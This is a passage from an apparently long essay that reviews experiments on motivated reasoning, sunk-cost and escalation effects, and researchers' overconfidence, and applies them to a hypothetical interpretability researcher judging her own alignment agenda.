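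With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 60 percentage points. But another experiment, with 80 students, gave a similar result. These students tested stereotypes they had supplied themselves, such as "all women are bad drivers", and could turn over as many cards as they liked. Of those testing an unflattering rule about their own group, 52% found the right cards, compared with 16% of everyone else. Group members did no better than outsiders at testing flattering rules about their group, so familiarity with the stereotype cannot explain the result.

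Dawson and colleagues explain that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome claim, and almost any claim has something in its favour. They ask "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one and look for an exception. The students who felt threatened reasoned better than the others. So a critic who reads only Marta's objections to the comparison may find nothing wrong with them, and would do better to look at the favourable results that she never scrutinised.

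Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found the same uneven effort when people judged political arguments. In two studies published in 2006, they asked roughly 260 political science students to set their feelings aside and rate arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students rated the arguments on their own side as stronger. Those with firm opinions and a lot of political knowledge spent a quarter to a half longer on arguments they disliked. They also wrote down more thoughts about those arguments, and most of the extra thoughts were attacks. When they could choose what to read, they mostly chose sources that agreed with them. Many ended up with more extreme opinions.

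That hardening seems to be unusual. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later gave more than 10,000 Americans factual corrections on 52 political issues and found almost no case in which people moved away from the facts. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda describes, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. After reading about a single study, both groups moved towards its conclusion. They returned to their old opinions, and held them more strongly, only after the experimenters gave them a list of criticisms of each study, which they could use selectively. An alignment researcher who has worked in the field for four years doesn't need such a list, because they already know the standard criticisms of its methods.

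### The size of the effect

In a 2019 meta-analysis, Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments on political bias, with more than 18,000 participants. In each experiment, people judged information that was identical except for whether it suited their politics. People tended to rate information more favorably when it suited their politics, with an average correlation of 0.245. The correlation was almost the same for liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255).

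A correlation of that size means that the average ratings of welcome and unwelcome information differ by about half a standard deviation. On a seven-point scale where most ratings fall within a point and a half of the average, the gap is about three quarters of a point. Suppose one person reads a study whose result she likes, and another reads the same study with the result reversed so that he dislikes it. With a correlation of 0.245, she gives the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if nobody were biased. Whether the result was welcome accounts for only 6% of the variation in ratings, and the rest comes from differences between raters and between the things they rate.

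This is a moderate effect by the standards of psychology, and most readers of a single review would never notice it. But it is an average for one judgment, and researchers form a view of an agenda by making hundreds of such judgments, nearly all with the same preference.

### Wanting something and already believing it

Most of the 51 experiments can't distinguish between people doubting a result because it is unwelcome and doubting it because it is surprising. Someone who opposes gun control usually also believes that it doesn't work, so a study showing that it does work is both unwelcome and surprising to him, and he may rate it lower for either reason. Doubting a surprising result is often sensible, as when a physicist assumes that a faulty cable caused a faster-than-light measurement.

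Kunda tried to separate the effects of motivation and prior beliefs in 1987 with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little. Men presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article, and how much coffee they drank made no difference to how convincing they found it.

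Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto measured beliefs and wishes directly in 2024. As Hutmacher and colleagues describe the study, participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy. Some knew its results, and the others provided a baseline because they had no results to like or dislike. Participants who knew the results rated the methods lower when the results went against their views, and beliefs and wishes each contributed to this. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that some people may believe a policy works because they want it to, and that measuring the two separately cannot remove this influence.

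Random assignment can separate the effect of group identity from the effect of prior knowledge. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) used it in two experiments with 1,411 American adults, reported in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a sham personality test and were then randomly assigned to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Next they judged whether statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece" were true or false. Because the assignment was random, members of Team Spain knew no more about Spain, on average, than the other participants did.

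The analysis measured how well a person tells true statements from false ones separately from how much convincing the person needs before accepting any statement, which psychologists call the acceptance threshold. A simple score would mix the two. Someone who accepts 60% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones tells them apart about as well, by this measure, as someone who accepts 70% of the true and 51% of the false, but the second person has a lower threshold. Hubeny and colleagues found that participants had lower thresholds for statements that flattered their own team and higher ones for statements that flattered the other.

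The shift was small, as one would expect when a sham quiz had picked the country each participant supported. Participants might also have been cheering for Spain without believing what they said. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* (Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt, 2024) tested whether real partisans do this. In earlier experiments, paying people for correct answers had often greatly reduced partisan bias about published statistics and debunked headlines, so some of that bias was probably insincere. Stein and colleagues gave 1,344 conservative and liberal Americans 20 political statements they were unlikely to have seen before. Payment did little to reduce bias about these statements, which suggests that the participants believed their answers. Claims about what an agenda will achieve in ten years are much more like these unfamiliar statements than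 the published statistics, because nobody can look up the answer.

### Group identity and the clever partisan

Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition holds that people judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group. It predicts that people on opposite sides will disagree more about what the evidence shows if they are good with numbers, because they are better equipped to read it in their group's favor. If people instead misread evidence out of ignorance or laziness, those who are better with numbers should disagree less. In an article published in 2017, Kahan and three colleagues tested these predictions on about 1,100 American adults. One group saw figures for a new skin cream.

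| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The cream appears to do harm, since 75% of the people who used it got better, against 84% of those who didn't. It is easy to conclude that the cream works, because 223 is by far the largest number. As expected, people who scored well on a test of numeracy, or skill with numbers, got this right more often. Other participants saw the same numbers, but the rows were cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were falls and rises in crime.

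On the gun problem, less numerate people were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it did not. Among more numerate people, the gap was 45 points. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that numerate people stopped at the tempting answer when they liked it and did the arithmetic when they didn't. Dawson's students behaved the same way, but here only people who could do the arithmetic were able to.

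This "motivated numeracy" result became famous partly because it implies that clever people are more at risk than everyone else. But it depends on a difference between two gaps, which is hard to measure well with a sample of 1,100. Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with a larger sample and a preregistered analysis plan, and did not reproduce the finding that numeracy widens the gap. In 2023 Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample chosen to represent the American population. *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, a study of judgments about climate change and security and migration, found only weak and inconsistent links between people's bias and their political knowledge or education. Hutmacher and colleagues cite several recent studies in which better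 scientific reasoning went with less bias, several in which people used their skill to defend what they already thought, and a few that found no stable differences between individuals.

So there's no good reason to think that skill makes people more biased, but it doesn't reliably protect them from bias either. The numerate participants were better at arithmetic, but in the large samples they were about as partisan as everyone else. Marta's doctorate in physics is a good reason to trust her calculations, but not to think her impact claim is less biased.

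Identity may also matter less than Kahan supposed, because people on different sides trust different sources. In *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, trust in the news media predicted Americans' mistaken beliefs about the virus more consistently than their ideology or party did. Someone who sincerely trusts a bad newspaper will be wrong in a partisan direction without protecting his identity. *Facts Over Partisanship* reports three experiments that test the two explanations against each other. Participants repeatedly received messages from sources on their own side and on the other side, and then learned who had been right. At first they gave more weight to their own side, especially if they strongly disliked the other, but they adjusted their trust as they learned how reliable each source was. Marta too may listen to her own group mainly because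 she thinks its members are better scientists. Her picture would be just as one-sided, but she would probably be easier to correct if somebody could show her which colleagues had been right.

### Scientists as subjects

A few experiments have tested how scientists judge papers. In 1977 Michael Mahoney sent a manuscript to 75 reviewers for a psychology journal. Every copy described the same experiment, but some reported results that supported the school of thought most of the reviewers belonged to, and others reported results that contradicted it. Reviewers who got the unwelcome results rated the same methods much lower.

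The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had not intended. About 71% of the reviewers who received unwelcome findings noticed it, compared with 25% of those who received welcome ones. Each version went to only about 15 people, so these percentages are rough. Still, they match the pattern in the card experiments, since the scientists who felt threatened were more likely to find the real error.

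Jonathan Koehler (1993) ran one experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and another with practising researchers on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. Both groups rated the quality of research reports higher when the reports agreed with their views. The effect was larger for broad judgments, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the experimenters had randomised properly. Kunda's account predicts this, because a broad judgment leaves more room for justification.

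Koehler also argued that the scientists' behaviour might be defensible. Suppose a scientist is 80% sure that a hypothesis is true, and a new study has an even chance of being sound. Sound studies get the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed ones 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the study is sound is 60% if it agrees with her and 34% if it disagrees. She would therefore rate the agreeing study much more highly even with no stake in the answer. But she would be wrong to then ignore a disagreeing study because of its low rating and stay 80% sure. That would be circular, since she rated the study low only because it disagreed with her. The same numbers imply that her confidence should fall to about 63%.

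These experiments show that scientists judge papers partly by their conclusions, but not how much of this comes from wishes rather than beliefs. Neither Mahoney nor Koehler separated the two as cleanly as Hubeny and colleagues did in their study of the public.

### The bias blind spot

Marta could agree with all of this and still believe that it applies mainly to other people. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found in 2002 that people usually react this way. They described eight biases to Stanford students, including the habit of taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, and asked how much each one affected them and how much it affected the average American. The students thought they were less affected. Travellers surveyed at an airport gave similar answers.

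Most people can't be less biased than average, so many who rate themselves that way must be wrong. Pronin and her colleagues observed this mistake directly in students, who first rated their own qualities against those of their classmates. The researchers then told those who had placed themselves above average that people tend to do this, and asked how accurate their ratings had been. Only 24% said they had probably rated themselves too highly, while 63% stood by their ratings and 13% thought they had been too modest.

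Kunda's account suggests why being told about bias doesn't help. When Marta wonders whether she is biased, she examines her own thinking. She remembers weighing the comparison carefully and finding two real faults in it. She doesn't remember wanting to find them, because the wish influenced her search without her noticing. When she wonders whether a rival is biased, she can't examine his thoughts, so she judges him by what he did, which was to defend his own agenda again.

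Intelligence doesn't seem to remove the blind spot. Richard West and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who did better on tests of thinking ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's. Stanford University's *New study shows that partisanship trumps truth* describes research in which people judged real and invented news stories, and those who were surest that their own political side was unbiased were the most biased. Participants were also more likely to reject true stories they disliked than to accept false ones they liked. If researchers behave the same way, they will be more likely to dismiss good criticism of an agenda than to believe bad papers in its favour.

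### From the laboratory to an alignment researcher

Most of these subjects were students or paid online volunteers. They judged political or personal questions for a few minutes, and their careers did not depend on the answer. Alignment researchers differ from them in each of these ways, and some of the differences make motivated reasoning more likely while others make it less likely.

Marta's expertise probably makes little difference to how biased her view of the whole agenda is. She can spot real faults that a student in an experiment would miss, but she also has more objections ready for any result she dislikes. The studies of numeracy and of scientists give no sign that either effect reliably outweighs the other. Her knowledge should help her judge whether a particular result is correct, because colleagues can check her objections.

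Experiments on political topics may overstate the bias in alignment researchers. Many people grow up in a party, marry within it and hear its opponents described as wicked. Few alignment researchers are that attached to sparse autoencoders, and their profession at least officially admires people who change their minds. The bias may not disappear, though, since even the meaningless Team Spain allegiance moved people's thresholds. Some researchers also have most of their friends in the same small field, and they may lose more by leaving an agenda than most voters would by changing their minds about gun control.

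Because the experiments last only a few minutes, they can overstate bias in some judgments and understate it in others. Unlike the participants, Marta can rerun a study or sleep on it, and over months the evidence on a narrow technical question may become too strong to explain away. Hutmacher and colleagues cite research suggesting that people faced with an overwhelming amount of unwelcome evidence reach a tipping point and change their view. But Marta gets hardly any evidence on whether her agenda reduces risk, so extra time mostly gives her longer to build a justification, as it did for Taber and Lodge's students. A short experiment therefore probably understates the bias in beliefs about risk reduction.

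Having a career at stake almost certainly makes the bias worse. A student loses nothing by conceding that a study of capital punishment was sound, but if Marta concedes that simple classifiers beat her features, she may have to retrain, disappoint two students and explain herself to a funder. She also has far more reason than the student to get the answer right, but that may not reduce her bias. Kunda suggested that when people badly want a particular conclusion, a wish to be accurate may increase the bias, because they work harder on the justification. In 1990 she could find no serious experimental test of the idea.

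The experimenters also chose what most participants read, whereas a researcher chooses for herself. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people generally prefer information that agrees with them, though the strength of this preference varies a lot between studies, and that it appears even when clinical psychologists make diagnoses. Marta decides which papers to read, which experiments to run and which baselines to compare her features against. If she leaves out the simple classifier because it seems uninteresting, she can judge all her results fairly and still be too hopeful.

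## Experiments on sunk costs, effort and ownership

Marta chose interpretability herself, has spent four years on it and wrote much of the software her group uses. Psychologists and management researchers have run separate experiments on the effects of choosing something, investing in it and making it, mostly by asking people to imagine that they run a company.

### Responsibility for a failing choice

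In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a finance officer in a company whose earnings were falling. The directors wanted to put an extra $10 million of research money into one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students studied the figures, picked a division and wrote a short justification. Others read that a different officer had already picked one. All of them then saw the next five years of results. For half the students, the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and for the rest the reverse was true. The students then had another $20 million to divide between the divisions.

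Students who had picked a division and then watched it fail gave it the most money, about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. All the students read that the company had already spent $10 million, so the amount of sunk money can't explain the gap. Staw attributed it to self-justification, because adding money let students keep believing they had chosen sensibly, while taking it away would have meant admitting a mistake.

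But the students may also have started with different beliefs. Those who picked the consumer division presumably thought it was the better one, while those who inherited the choice would often have preferred the other division. The two groups could then interpret the same five bad years differently without any wish to justify themselves. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued in 2009, based on their own experiments, that such preferences account for much of the effect of responsibility. Marta is in the same position as the students who chose, because she joined an agenda she already found promising.

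Other researchers have often failed to reproduce Staw's result. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which participants chose a division and saw it fail, and found no escalation. Some participants cut the money for their division and the others split the funds about equally. In *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, responsibility and bad results both increased escalation, but people also escalated without them.

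Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers reported a closer replication in Economics and Business Review (2021). They translated Staw's materials into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people, about 50% more than Staw had. Participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, and having made the first choice themselves had no detectable effect. However, Białek and colleagues left out the written justification because they thought writing it would make people remember their choice better. Writing it may also have committed Staw's students to their choice, so the omission matters for testing his theory.

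Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, part of an online catalogue of replications, lists the 2021 failure and a 2022 study by Thomas Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, which it records as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. So the fact that Marta chose her agenda is weaker evidence of bias than the fame of Staw's experiment suggests.

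### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer varied past spending. Students forecast the success of an imaginary aircraft and decided whether to pay for it. One group read that a company had already invested $10 million and completed 90% of the project when a rival began selling a faster and far more economical plane. Of these 48 students, 41 (85%) chose to spend the last 10% of the funds. Another group read that an employee had suggested spending the last $1 million of the research budget on such an aircraft when the rival plane was already on sale. Only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

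A student might reasonably expect a $1 million plane to be worse than a $10 million one. To rule out this explanation, Arkes and Blumer repeated the second version with a price of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 agreed. But these students were asked to spend ten times as much as the group with the nearly finished plane, so their reluctance is easier to justify, and the $1 million version remains the fairer comparison.

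People also honour sunk costs that someone else has incurred. When the story was about a company called Acme and the student was not its president, 37 of 58 students (64%) would still finish the plane, and 2 of 37 (5%) would start one. Being president made students more willing to finish it, but most of the effect remained when they had no stake. Białek and colleagues mention Christopher Olivola's finding that people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake if another person had put time, effort and money into it. A funder can therefore make the same error by renewing Marta's grant because of the four years she has spent.

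Arkes and Blumer observed real behaviour by selling season tickets at the Ohio University Theater's ticket window. They charged each of the first 60 buyers one of three prices, in an order randomised beforehand, and later counted the ticket stubs. They excluded six people who had come as couples.

| Price paid | Buyers | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
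|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In Arkes and Blumer's experiment with theater season tickets, buyers who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets in the first half of the season than those who had received a discount, although attending cost nothing more for any of them. The difference had mostly gone by the second half. The experiment appears in many textbooks, but its evidence is thin. A test across all three prices and both halves found no significant effect of price. Arkes and Blumer got a significant result only by comparing pairs of groups within the first half, using a one-sided test. In a much larger field experiment in Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues sold households a water purification solution at different prices and found no sign that those who paid more used more of it.

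Another of Arkes and Blumer's scenarios is weaker evidence for a sunk cost effect than it looks. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 (54%) chose the $100 trip. But when other students read that they had won a free trip and could pick either one, 44 of 86 (51%) also chose the one worth $100. Many students may simply treat an expensive trip as the better one, although Arkes and Blumer took this comparison as a test of personal involvement.

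*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) pooled 100 samples from research published between 1976 and 2013. On average, people with a larger sunk cost favoured the option they had invested in by half a standard deviation, about the same size as the political bias that Ditto and colleagues measured. For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average was 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.62). *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* covers 20 experiments and reports a large average effect, stronger for information technology projects than for others.

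Results varied between studies far more than chance would produce, and published averages may be too high if researchers did not publish null results. Roth and colleagues calculated that it would take 148 missing studies with no effect to bring the overall average down to 0.2, but they did not estimate how many such studies exist.

Real stakes may also change the result. In a computer game by Daniel Friedman and colleagues, players paid to sail to an island and then paid again to dig for treasure there. Most ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral reported in 2020 that the same participants honoured sunk costs in imaginary scenarios but did the reverse in a task where they had to act. However, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell replicated the sunk cost effect in 2021. These results suggest that the effect exists but depends on conditions that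 nobody has fully identified, and that answers to imaginary scenarios may exaggerate it.

### Finishing and not wasting

The aircraft scenario also confounds spending with progress. The company that had spent 90% of the money had also finished 90% of the plane, so students may have wanted to finish the plane rather than justify the money already spent. Howard Garland found in 1990 that people's willingness to pay for a project rose steadily with the share of the budget already spent, but in such experiments a larger share spent usually also means a project nearer its end. In 1993 Donald Conlon and Garland varied money spent and progress independently and found that willingness to continue rose with progress, while the money spent made little difference.

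Wanting to finish a project can be sensible when a small extra payment buys the whole benefit. It becomes a bias when the finished project is not worth even that last payment, as with a plane that is already worse than a rival's.

Arkes and Blumer's explanation was that people do not want to appear wasteful, and some of their scenarios test this without an unfinished project. In one, a printing company has just spent $200,000 on new equipment when a bankrupt competitor offers it a far better press for $10,000. Of the students who read that the company had spent the money on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 (77%) would buy the press. Of those who read that it had spent the money on a new press, only 43 of 81 (53%) would. The bargain press offered the same proportional gain in speed and the same cost savings in both cases. Students who declined wrote comments such as "I already have a good, new press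 that costs a lot of money."

The press scenario is close to Marta's situation. Her colleague's simple classifier makes her own software look like an unnecessary purchase, which gives her a reason to dislike the classifier even if it would improve her work. Later tests have partly supported the motive. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered replication of Arkes's 1996 experiments on waste, reproduced the results of two of the three studies. In one of these, participants rated minimising waste as the most important reason for their choice.

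### Valuing what one has made

People may also overvalue a thing because they worked on it. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills made some students go through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group. Those students liked the dull discussion that followed more than students with a mild initiation or none did. Arkes and Blumer doubted that this explains sunk cost effects, because people who keep putting money into a failing investment seldom come to enjoy it. Marta enjoys much of her work, so effort could raise her opinion of it more than it would for an investor.

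In 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely found that people valued things more when they had made them themselves, and named this the IKEA effect. In one experiment, participants who had assembled a plain storage box bid 78 cents for it on average, while others who had only inspected an assembled box bid 48 cents. In another, people who had folded paper cranes and frogs bid 23 cents for their own, nearly as much as the 27 cents other participants bid for origami by experts. Other participants bid only about 5 cents for the amateur work, though the makers had expected others to value it as highly as they did.

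Responsibility for a choice can't explain these bids, since the experimenters decided what each person would make. But the effect depended on finishing. Participants who stopped before the last steps of assembling a box bid much less for it than those who completed one, and people who built a Lego set and then took it apart no longer valued it more highly for having built it. So effort alone didn't make people value an object more. An experimenter can separate the IKEA effect from the wish to finish by when each appears, since the wish to finish affects decisions about an incomplete project, while the IKEA effect raises the value of something that already works.

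Marta has finished software and papers, but not a tool that catches deceptive models. She may overvalue the software and treat her high opinion of it as evidence about the agenda. The bids came from students and passers-by who had spent minutes on objects worth less than a dollar or two, so they don't show how much she might overvalue it. They also don't show that pride changes forecasts, since someone can pay extra for their own paper crane without expecting it to sell.

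In a 2016 study of the circus industry, Justin Berg asked 339 professionals, some who create acts and some who manage or select them, to predict how well new acts would do with audiences. He compared their predictions with the responses of more than 13,000 audience members. Creators predicted the success of other people's novel acts better than managers did, but they had no such advantage when judging their own.

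Berg's result suggests that making things teaches people something about quality that is hard to apply to their own work. The study is a better model of an impact claim than a bid for a paper crane is, because the creators in the study had professional experience and were predicting how others would respond. If the result carries over, Marta would be a good judge of a colleague's agenda and a worse judge of her own, while a funder who has never done research would lack her advantage in judging either. But the creators had watched many acts succeed or fail, and Marta has no such record to learn from, so she may be less skilled at judging colleagues' agendas than they were at judging other people's acts.

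### From imaginary companies to an alignment agenda

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues found that people escalated their commitment more when they were personally responsible for the first decision, felt their self-image was threatened, had more experience and confidence, or were close to completing the project. People also escalated more when they were uncertain about the decision, and less when they had information about what else the money could buy. Among the social conditions, belonging to a close group mattered most.

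Marta chose her agenda, is experienced and confident, has many friends in the field, and knows much less about rival agendas than about her own. All of these should make her more likely to persist. Public scrutiny may matter less than one would expect. Researchers who compared public and private decisions found that people escalated their commitment about equally often in both, and suggested that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them. If so, Marta would still want to look consistent in an anonymous survey.

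An interpretability researcher can't be close to completing her agenda, because nobody knows what a finished one would look like. The wish to finish should therefore affect her less than it affected the students in the experiment with the 90% finished plane. But she always has a paper or software release that is nearly done. Each may be worth finishing on its own, and by the time it is out she will usually have started another. She could spend years on the agenda this way without ever deciding that it is worth those years. She might also come to believe that reliable tools are one or two advances away, and so feel almost finished without evidence that she is.

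Marta's feedback is also more ambiguous than any in the experiments. Arkes and Blumer told students that the rival's plane was better, and 85% of those with a nearly finished project carried on anyway. Marta has one comparison, on one task, with an old version of her software. She can explain that result away more easily than the students could, but she also has better reasons to carry on. Experimenters who make a failure unmistakable can be fairly confident that persisting is a mistake, but someone observing Marta usually can't.

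In a 1990 study, Garland and colleagues asked petroleum geologists about an oil field where earlier wells had come up dry. The more dry wells there were, the less willing the geologists were to drill again and the less likely they thought oil was. A dry well is both a lost investment and plain evidence about the next well, and the geologists were used to reading such evidence. Arkes and Blumer's students, by contrast, gave higher forecasts when they had money in the plane. Marta would probably behave more like the geologists if her experiments gave equally direct evidence about whether her agenda will reduce risk. In another experiment, twelve volunteers tended to persist wrongly when leaving was only slightly better, and did so less when it was much better. Researchers can rarely see clearly how much agendas differ in their effect on risk.

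Marta has spent time rather than money, and most of the evidence is about money. Roth and colleagues excluded studies of time unless they could convert it to money at an hourly wage. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* (Petrov, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2001 finding by Dilip Soman that sunk time influences people less than sunk money. But in Roth and colleagues' analysis of decisions to continue a project, the effect was larger after long delays between the first investment and the later one. Their estimate of this increase is very uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 2 standard deviations. The experiments also don't show whether years spent on a career affect people's decisions in the same way as an hour or a hundred dollars.

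In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that an earlier mistake affected how far managers escalated their commitment to their next project, and that the effect depended on whether they had kept a failing project or dropped a promising one. Students in most of the experiments in this section have no such record. Marta left physics, and how she now judges that decision may influence how she judges the next one.

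The airline's case and Marta's differ most in what the past investment left behind. The airline's $10 million bought a plane that a rival had already made obsolete, while Marta still has the skills and software from her four years. Arkes and Blumer could give two groups the same prospects and change only the past spending. Nobody can repeat that comparison on Marta, because without those four years she would have different prospects.

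She can still overestimate what she would lose by leaving interpretability. Knowing how to train large networks, design a fair experiment and supervise students would help her in almost any alignment agenda. Only part of her skill, such as knowing how to tune a sparse autoencoder, would lose its value if she left. If she treats all four years as tied to interpretability, she will make much the same mistake as the students who turned down a better press because they already owned a good one.

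## How scientists rate, defend and abandon their own work

Researchers have studied scientists as they submitted papers, analysed data, learned that a finding had not held up, or moved to another field. Unlike students who imagine running an airline in an experiment, these scientists had something real at stake. But nobody assigned them their projects or opinions at random, so most of the patterns have more than one plausible cause.

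### Predicting the fate of one's own papers

*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. A few days after the deadline, the survey asked them to estimate the probability that the conference would accept each of their papers. The question included the conference's acceptance rate over the previous four years, which was about 21%. The median estimate was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

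About half the answers were 75% or higher, and more than 5% were 100%. Answers of up to 35% matched the real acceptance rates quite well. Above 35%, higher answers did not go with higher acceptance rates, so an author who said 90% was no more likely to have the paper accepted than one who said 45%.

Rastogi and colleagues scored each answer by squaring its distance from the outcome, counting acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, so lower scores are better. The most senior authors, whom the conference had invited to oversee reviewers, averaged 0.33, and those invited to review averaged 0.36, a difference that could be due to chance. Authors with neither invitation did worse. All three groups would have done better by ignoring what they knew about their papers. Answering 50% for every paper would have scored 0.25, and copying the 21% from the question would have scored 0.19.

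Predicting paper acceptance meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for learning better than almost any other judgment in a research career. Researchers get a clear decision within four months, and senior authors have received dozens of them. If their predictions are still so far off after that much feedback, Marta's sense of whether her agenda will reduce risk could be even further off, because she gets no feedback on it.

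Authors were too optimistic even allowing for how hard these decisions are to predict. The organisers sent 10% of the submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 23% of them. If each committee accepted about a quarter of these papers, a paper that one committee accepted had only a slightly better than even chance with the other. The median author gave her paper a 70% chance of acceptance, which would have been too high even if she had known that another committee had accepted it.

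It is harder to say how much of the error comes from wanting the paper to succeed. Only about 27% of the possible answers came in, although the respondents' papers did no better or worse than average. Authors were promised confidentiality but may still have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers or co-authors. An author may also overrate her paper's chances because she finds nothing wrong with it and forgets how many sound papers the conference rejects, and she would make the same mistake about a stranger's paper. Asking authors to predict whether other people's papers would be accepted would have separated attachment from neglect of the acceptance rate, but Rastogi and colleagues did not do this.

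Authors were better at comparing their own papers with each other. Those with several submissions ranked them by scientific contribution. When the conference accepted one of two papers and rejected the other, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Co-authors who ranked the same two joint papers agreed 68% of the time, only slightly more often than authors agreed with the conference. Authors seem to be too optimistic about all their papers while still knowing something about which are best. A funder might therefore learn more by asking Marta to rank her five projects than by asking her for five probabilities. But her ranking would not show how interpretability compares with other agendas, because all five are interpretability projects.

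Rastogi and colleagues also asked authors, after they had seen the first reviews, whether their opinion of their paper's contribution had changed. Among authors whose papers the conference later rejected, about half had changed their minds and more than 30% had become more positive, so at most about a fifth had become more negative. These authors may have heard the praise and ignored the criticism, but only 12% of the possible answers came in, some authors with bad reviews had already withdrawn their papers, and reviews of a paper that narrowly misses acceptance can be encouraging.

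### Rating one's own conduct and field

Researchers can also overrate their own methods. *Bounded research ethicality* (Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög, 2024) reports a preregistered survey that asked researchers in Sweden how well they followed good research practice compared with colleagues in their field. Pesquisa FAPESP reports that 55% considered themselves as good as most colleagues, 44% better and 1% worse. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers overestimate their own honesty*, 11,050 of the more than 33,000 people who received the questionnaire answered it, and careful researchers may have been more willing to reply.

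Gustav Tinghög called the result a statistical impossibility, but it is possible if nearly everyone behaves well and a few people behave very badly. The answers to the other question are harder to defend, because researchers in every academic field rated their own field above others, and they can't all be right. The tendency was strongest in medicine.

"Good research practice" is also vague enough for people to define it by what they do well, as Dunning found with traits such as sensitivity. An interpretability researcher might take it to mean careful inspection, while a benchmark builder might take it to mean large samples. Each could then sincerely believe that the other's field has lower standards, and give the other's criticism too little weight. However, Lindkvist and colleagues relied on self-reports and could not check them against what people did.

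### Analysing data with an opinion

Optimism about a finished paper matters less if the research behind it is sound. Some researchers have studied whether scientists' wishes also influence their results.

Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke published an experiment in 2022 in which 158 researchers in 71 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they started, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams' 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and his colleagues concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences.

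Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and disagreed with the 2022 analysis, which had compared teams that made similar choices of method. If opinions affect results through the choice of method, that comparison removes the effect. When they dropped this restriction, Borjas and Breznau found that teams who favoured immigration reported more positive effects and teams who opposed it more negative ones. Five choices of method, including whether to measure immigration by the number of foreign-born residents or by yearly arrivals, accounted for about two thirds of the gap.

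Borjas and Breznau also used the ratings that teams had given each other's methods without seeing any results. Methods used by teams with moderate views scored 0.35 standard deviations above the average, those of anti-immigration teams 0.03 above it, and those of pro-immigration teams 0.33 below it. The reviewers may have preferred conventional methods, which are not necessarily the most accurate.

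However, the finding is fragile. Only nine of the 71 teams opposed immigration. In the raw data, the average estimates were 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. This gap of 0.033 rises to 0.085 only when the analysis compares teams with similar academic backgrounds. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, object to Borjas and Breznau's comparison because a team that is alone in its category has no other team to be compared with, so its results don't affect the estimated gap. They say this happened to four teams whose 80 estimates contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer statistically significant once those teams count.

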